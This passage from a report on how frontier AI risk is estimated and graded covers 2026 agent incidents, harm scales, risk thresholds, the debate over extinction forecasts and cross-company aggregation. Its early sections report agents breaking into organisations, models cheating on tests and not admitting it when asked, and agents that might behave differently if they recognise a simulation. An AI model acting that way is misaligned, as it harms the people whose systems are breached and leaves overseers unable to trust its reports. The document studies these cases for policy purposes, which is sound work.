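Nobody knows how many other near misses went unnoticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions, and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April. Counts based on disclosed cases are therefore lower limits. An earlier step in the pathway appears to be common, since AISI found that every model it tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

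### How large was the harm?

None of these incidents is known to have caused any deaths. The cost of their direct damage is harder to estimate, because stolen credentials lead to losses mainly if someone uses them later. If investigation and repairs at Hugging Face cost $20 million (an invented figure), the breach would be in HSL-1, the lowest level on the harm scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, and would be one-fiftieth of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. OpenAI's losses may have been larger, since it delayed major training runs.

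None of the six incidents described above (the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three, AISI's and the Medicare case) is known to have caused severe harm, but six outcomes are too few to show that the chance of it is low. If each incident had an independent one in three chance of causing severe harm, all six would pass without it about 9% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the chance per incident is 39%. (The rule of three would give 50%, but it is a poor approximation for so few events.) Few people would put the true chance anywhere near 39%, but their confidence has to come from knowing what the agents did and how the defences worked.

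### A warning or a confirmation?

One reading is that the incidents fit the earlier low estimates, because those estimates concerned catastrophes and no catastrophe happened. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing. People who hold this view can fairly say that testers removed the protections on purpose, and that the incidents showed what those protections normally prevent.

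The other reading is that what happened in July was a near miss. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. AISI points out that in several of its cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding, and that this may not stop a more capable agent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the breach and the absence of a catastrophe should each change an estimate. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that AI agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a 10% chance that the figure is 1 in 100. Her overall estimate of the annual risk is 0.11%. She also thinks that a breach like July's had a 10% chance of happening if the lower figure is right and a 50% chance if the higher one is. After the breach, the probability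 that the higher figure is right rises to 36%, and her overall estimate more than triples to 0.36%. The absence of a catastrophe barely lowers it, because even at the higher figure, 99 years out of 100 have no catastrophe.

The limited harm is therefore a poor reason to leave an estimate unchanged. An assessor would have a better reason if she had already expected breaches of this kind. If she had thought July's breach equally likely in both worlds, it would give her no evidence about which one she was in. The testers' own accounts suggest that they had not expected it, so they should probably have raised their estimates. The size of the increase depends on numbers like the 10% and 50% above, which nobody has measured.

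Investigators could reduce that uncertainty by finding out what the agents would have done next. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries to examine whether an agent would have behaved worse in different circumstances. For example, investigators could replay the July situation in a simulation with an opportunity to cause serious damage and count how many agents take it. That would directly estimate the probability of a later step, although agents that recognised the simulation would bias the result.

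Any such estimate would soon be out of date. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That result implies a success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions, with 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach, failed every time. Help Net Security notes that the network had no human defenders, that some standard Windows protections were off, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real companies may be harder to break into, or easier if they have neglected old systems. But a risk model based on Sol's record would have put the probability of a successful break-in near zero, when a newer model from the same company succeeded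 every time.

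## How the cases compare

The EU Code and the AI companies set thresholds, mainly by capability, and attach consequences to crossing them. The researchers and forecasters who published probabilities of harm from AI mostly attached no consequences to those estimates.

| Case | Graded quantity | Unit | Source of probabilities | Who judges | Consequence of crossing a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
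| EU Code, final text | Capability for tiers, risk for estimates | Test results; words, percentages or euros | Any state-of-the-art method the provider chooses | The provider, under AI Office review | The provider may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Reactor Safety Study | Risk | Deaths and core melts per reactor-year | Component records, fault trees, judgement | A team working for the regulator | None in the study; US operators now face a limit on core damage |
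| Six-level harm scale | Harm, then risk | Deaths, dollars, jobs; risk levels 0–9 | Judgement to within a power of ten | Any assessor | Depends on who uses the scale |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability levels | Capability | Test results and expert findings | None published | The company | Stronger safeguards |
| Nine cyber models | Risk | Expected dollars a year | Crime statistics, human and simulated experts | Researchers | No line |
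| Epidemic forecasts | Risk | Yearly chance of a set death toll | Judgement, past events, one laboratory trial | Experts and superforecasters | No line |
| Misalignment estimates | Risk | A percentage (Carlsmith) or a word (Anthropic) | Judgement about premises or claims | One philosopher; the company | No line (Carlsmith); no published boundaries (Anthropic) |
| Agent incidents of 2026 | Behaviour | Share of test runs | Counts | The organisations that ran the tests | No line; OpenAI delayed training runs |

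Nuclear power is the exception, since US operators have to keep a calculated probability below a fixed limit.

### One risk on every scale

Suppose an assessor estimates a 1% chance per year that criminals will use a particular AI model in an attack that costs $2 billion and kills 60 people. The next table shows where this invented risk falls on the scales from earlier sections.

| Scale | Position of the risk |
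|---|---|
| EU Code, risk estimates | Any permitted format, from "moderate" to "1%, $2 billion" |
| EU Code, systemic risk tiers | No position without test results for the model |
| Six-level harm scale | HSL-2, "tragic"; risk level 4 or 5 |
| Berkeley's bands of deaths | Second band (11–100 deaths) |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic, if the incident is of a listed type |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Above the limit for money, below the one for deaths |
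| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Below severe harm |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm |
| High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2 | No position without test results for the model |
| Nine cyber models | $20 million a year, with the deaths left out |
| Epidemic forecasts | Wrong type of event, and far too few deaths |
| Carlsmith's fourth premise | 500 times too small |
| Anthropic's misalignment grades | Wrong type of risk, and no published ranges |
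| Rates from agent tests | No position without the number of runs |

Even the scales that can classify the event give it different severity ratings. It would be catastrophic under California's definition, and severe under one of OpenAI's policies but not the other.

The 1% annual probability causes separate problems. On the six-level scale, 1% is the boundary between two likelihood bands, so the risk level could be 4 or 5. Over five years the probability is 4.9%, and the level is clearly 5. The statutes contain no figure for probability, so the event would fall in the same class at 1 in 10 as at 1 in 1,000, unless a court found the smaller chance immaterial. Agent tests measure the probability per run. If people ran the model 10 million times a year, 1% a year would be about 1 in a billion per run, and testers would need about 3 billion runs without the event to show that the rate was no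 higher.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several examples of limits from established industries that combine deaths and probability. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident with 10 × N deaths is a yearly probability of 0.00001/N². For 60 deaths, N is 6 and the limit is 1 in 3.6 million, so the invented attack's probability is 36,000 times too high. Many regulators also limit each person's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. If the 60 victims all came from a country of 60 million people, each resident's yearly risk would be 1 in 100 million, so the same attack would meet this individual limit despite exceeding the Dutch limit for large accidents.

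Regulators also disagree with one another. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. An AI regulator who wanted to copy another industry's limit would first have to decide which industry AI resembles.

### The case for numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply cyber losses by ten, and yearly losses barely change, the modellers have to review their inputs. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly" fits almost any result. Numbers also let analysts compare AI with other technologies. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

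This check is hard in practice because AI models and criminals' methods change at the same time, so analysts can't easily attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues therefore want to register predictions before studies that compare people working with and without AI. Forecasters made similar predictions before the biology trial, and their median prediction for the AI group was about five times too high. Analysts could measure that error because the forecasters gave numbers instead of predicting only "substantial" help.

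Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and they propose a limited role for them. A company or regulator would set a limit on risk and use risk models to help derive capability thresholds from it, as in the earlier example with simulated break-ins. Expert judgement and principles of safe design would also inform the thresholds. The company would then rely mainly on capability tests to decide whether to release a model.

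If a company derives its cyber and biology thresholds from the same limit on expected deaths, it can compare them. A company that sets them separately may accept a hundred times more risk in one field than in the other without knowing it. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the result is acceptable.

With this approach, errors in the risk estimate still lead to errors in the capability threshold. If the risk doubles with every 10 points on a hacking test, an estimate that is ten times too low would put the threshold about 33 points too high, which could make it useless. If the risk instead rises tenfold with every 10 points, the same mistake would put the threshold only 10 points too high, which a safety margin could cover. The approach therefore works best where risk rises steeply with capability.

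Koessler and colleagues also see a modest direct use for risk estimates. A company whose estimate is above the limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, or order outside tests, without the release being automatically blocked. Many industries use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and if the risk is between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. In the UK nuclear industry the two limits are a factor of 100 apart, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can't move a plant from "unacceptable" to "broadly acceptable". AI estimates are often wrong by more than that, so a similar scheme for AI would need a wider middle band.

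### The case against forecasts of extinction

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They consider how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. Induction relies on past cases, as car insurers rely on accident records, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Deduction relies on a trusted theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or the loss of control over AI.

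That leaves subjective judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed even more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Overestimates of rare events can therefore go unnoticed. Under the same rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason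 to err upwards.

The figure of a hundred million depends on their set-up, where the two forecasters answer different questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the same rule. Researchers can therefore detect overestimation of rare events in fields with many such questions. No questions about AI extinction have known answers, so the objection about past cases still holds.

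Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a state restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They don't think a guess qualifies, though they don't object to companies using such forecasts privately. One reader replied below the essay that the uncertainty applies to their own position too. If nobody knows the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. They promise to argue for that claim in a later essay, but their criticism of the forecasts doesn't establish it.

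### What applies to cyber losses

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of past cases as a matter of degree, and this lack is much less serious for cyberattacks. Records of past attacks support an inductive estimate of the baseline, but the estimates of AI uplift in the nine cyber models come mostly from simulated experts. The sceptics' objection therefore applies to the uplift estimates, though new loss figures each year can expose large errors. Epidemic forecasts are in between, because they can draw on natural outbreaks and a laboratory trial but not on any known deliberate epidemic.

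The stakes also differ. At the six-level scale's rate of $10 million per life, the invented attack costs $2.6 billion, and the assessor's 1% estimate gives an expected loss of $26 million a year. If that estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the expected loss is between $2.6 million and $260 million a year. Anywhere in that range, a safeguard that prevents the attack is worth buying at $1 million a year but not at $1 billion. The accuracy of the estimate matters only for safeguards priced between $2.6 million and $260 million a year.

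Extinction forecasts rarely allow such a comparison, because a small probability multiplied by billions of lives can justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a 1% chance of extinction could support stopping AI development altogether. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

The sceptics do support forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record. According to a forum summary, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, supports using probabilities for a similar reason, which is that over time they show who predicts AI progress well. The EU Code's forecasts of when a company will reach its next capability tier are also milestone forecasts, so the sceptics could accept them if the tiers were clearly defined.

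### Scenarios with losses attached

*Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters price catastrophe scenarios written by other people, an approach modelled on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can check which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area.

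The insurers had to estimate losses but not probabilities, so the precedent supports only half of the proposal. Losses depend on where people and buildings are, which insurers know, but probabilities depend on what attackers decide to do. A detailed scenario is also only one of many possible attacks. The chance of a bomb at that corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, while the chance of a radiological attack on some American city is not. Underwriters who have priced ten scenarios still have to judge how much of the total risk those ten represent. Murray and colleagues face the same problem when they apply a general risk limit to a few modelled attacks.

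The proposal is more convincing as a way to find neglected dangers. Analysts who rely on history tend to assume that nothing worse than the past can happen, and repeated rounds of scenario writing can correct this. For example, more rounds might have added attacks like the Hugging Face breach to the nine cyber models.

Ziosi and colleagues list how to express risk estimates as an open problem in AI risk management. They warn that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. They also criticize capability thresholds, which mostly show that harm is possible and make safeguards hard to justify because they aren't tied to a concrete accident. Some dangers may arise from a family of interacting scenarios, with no single scenario to quantify. The EU Code's examples of acceptable formats don't solve this because they don't explain how to present uncertainty or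 several pathways at once.

### Numbers, then scenarios, then capabilities

After a meeting of experts in Oxford, Caputo and colleagues proposed that assessors define tiers by numbers where they can model the risk, by scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain, and by capabilities only if scenarios also fail. On a scenario-based scale, the complete scenario is the top tier and partial versions of it are lower tiers.

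Cybersecurity is the memo's main example of a field that suits numerical estimates. It has a baseline, and incident reports record many attacks. Caputo and colleagues also expect minor harms to appear before major ones, because AI will break into weak systems before hardened ones. The incidents of 2026 fit this expectation so far, since the known damage was small. But major harms may follow minor ones quickly, judging by how fast OpenAI's models went from failure to success on AISI's simulated network Zero Energy.

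The memo advises against numbers with "unacceptably large error bars" but doesn't define them, which leaves it unclear whether Righetti's epidemic forecast, with a 90% interval spanning a factor of 70, would qualify. A workable rule would be that an interval is too wide if the best decision differs between its two ends. The same interval could then be narrow enough to justify cheap checks on orders for synthetic genetic material but too wide to settle whether a company should withdraw a model.

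The memo points towards scenarios for misalignment because the severity of a loss of control is so hard to estimate. A scale of partial scenarios could have given the July 2026 break-ins a definite position, which "very low" and "low" do not. The weakness of such a scale is that a company learns it has reached a tier only after part of the scenario has happened, as with the sabotage example in the Code's third draft.

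AI companies mostly start with capabilities, which the memo ranks last among ways of defining a tier. Koessler and colleagues also want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, even though Jonas Schuett co-wrote both their paper and the memo. The two positions are compatible because the memo is about how to define a tier, while the paper is about what a company should check when it makes a decision. In the memo, capability tests are also expected to remain the starting point for assessing risk. The memo's preference for numbers deserves some caution, since several of its authors, including Malcolm Murray, develop numerical methods.

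The order works better for single steps than for whole fields. The epidemic calculation, for instance, combines good data on the number of graduates with a rate of attempts that is largely a guess. An assessor who had to give the whole field one label would either hide the guess by calling it "quantitative" or ignore the data by calling it "qualitative". Rasmussen's team made this distinction in 1975, when it calculated the probability of equipment failures and left sabotage out of the total.

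### Who should make the estimates

AI companies know the most about what their models can do and how people use them, but a high risk estimate can stop them from launching a product. Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk threshold strengthens the temptation to give a low estimate, because everyone knows in advance which number would cause a delay. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be greatest for the most capable models, which also pose the most risk.

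One remedy is to give each step of a pathway to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that the attackers acquire the material and another the chance that they release it. Koessler and colleagues suggest this so that no single assessor can easily steer the overall estimate. The method works only if each assessor knows which earlier steps to treat as successful.

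Governments have intelligence that companies lack about malicious groups and weak points in society. This information can matter as much as the model's abilities. Suppose a company knows that its model raises the success rate of an attack from 1% to 3%, and assumes that criminals make 10 attempts a year. It will expect 0.3 successes a year. If an intelligence agency knows that criminals make 100 attempts a year, the correct estimate is 3. Caputo and colleagues suggest that public bodies such as AISI should supply this information, with safeguards to prevent companies from gaining influence over them.

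Governments also have a stronger claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. Behrens and Özcan found a similar division of labour in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In each, a public agency defines acceptable risk, companies must show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check. AI companies, by contrast, mostly governed themselves. That has partly changed in the EU, but companies that follow the Code still write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

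### Adding up risk across companies

A good risk estimate for one model still leaves out the risk from other models on the market. Caputo and colleagues observe that discussion tends to focus on each company's procedures, although society accepts the combined risk from all the companies.

Many companies measure risk in a way that makes the total harder to see. They report marginal risk, the difference from a baseline, and some use competitors' models as the baseline. Suppose criminals have a 0.2% chance per year of carrying out the invented attack without AI, and a 1% chance with help from any one of three equally capable models, each from a different company. Each company can correctly calculate that withdrawing its own model would leave the chance at 1%, because criminals would use another. All three therefore report a marginal risk of zero, although together their models have added 0.8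 percentage points.

A moving baseline can also hide growth in risk. If every new model raises the existing risk by 10%, each step looks small, but ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies count their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

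US regulators once limited the risks from flying debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. They could do this because the original limits used the same unit. But AI risks range from financial loss to discrimination, and Ziosi and colleagues found no settled way to combine them, even for one model. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, or whether a company may offset it by reducing another risk.

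Nobody appears to publish a total risk estimate for the industry. The EU AI Office is well placed to attempt one, at least for cyber losses, because it receives risk estimates from several companies. The companies would all need to use the same unit and period, and a baseline without any comparable AI models. The present rules allow a company to answer only "moderate", and the Office could not include such an answer in the total.
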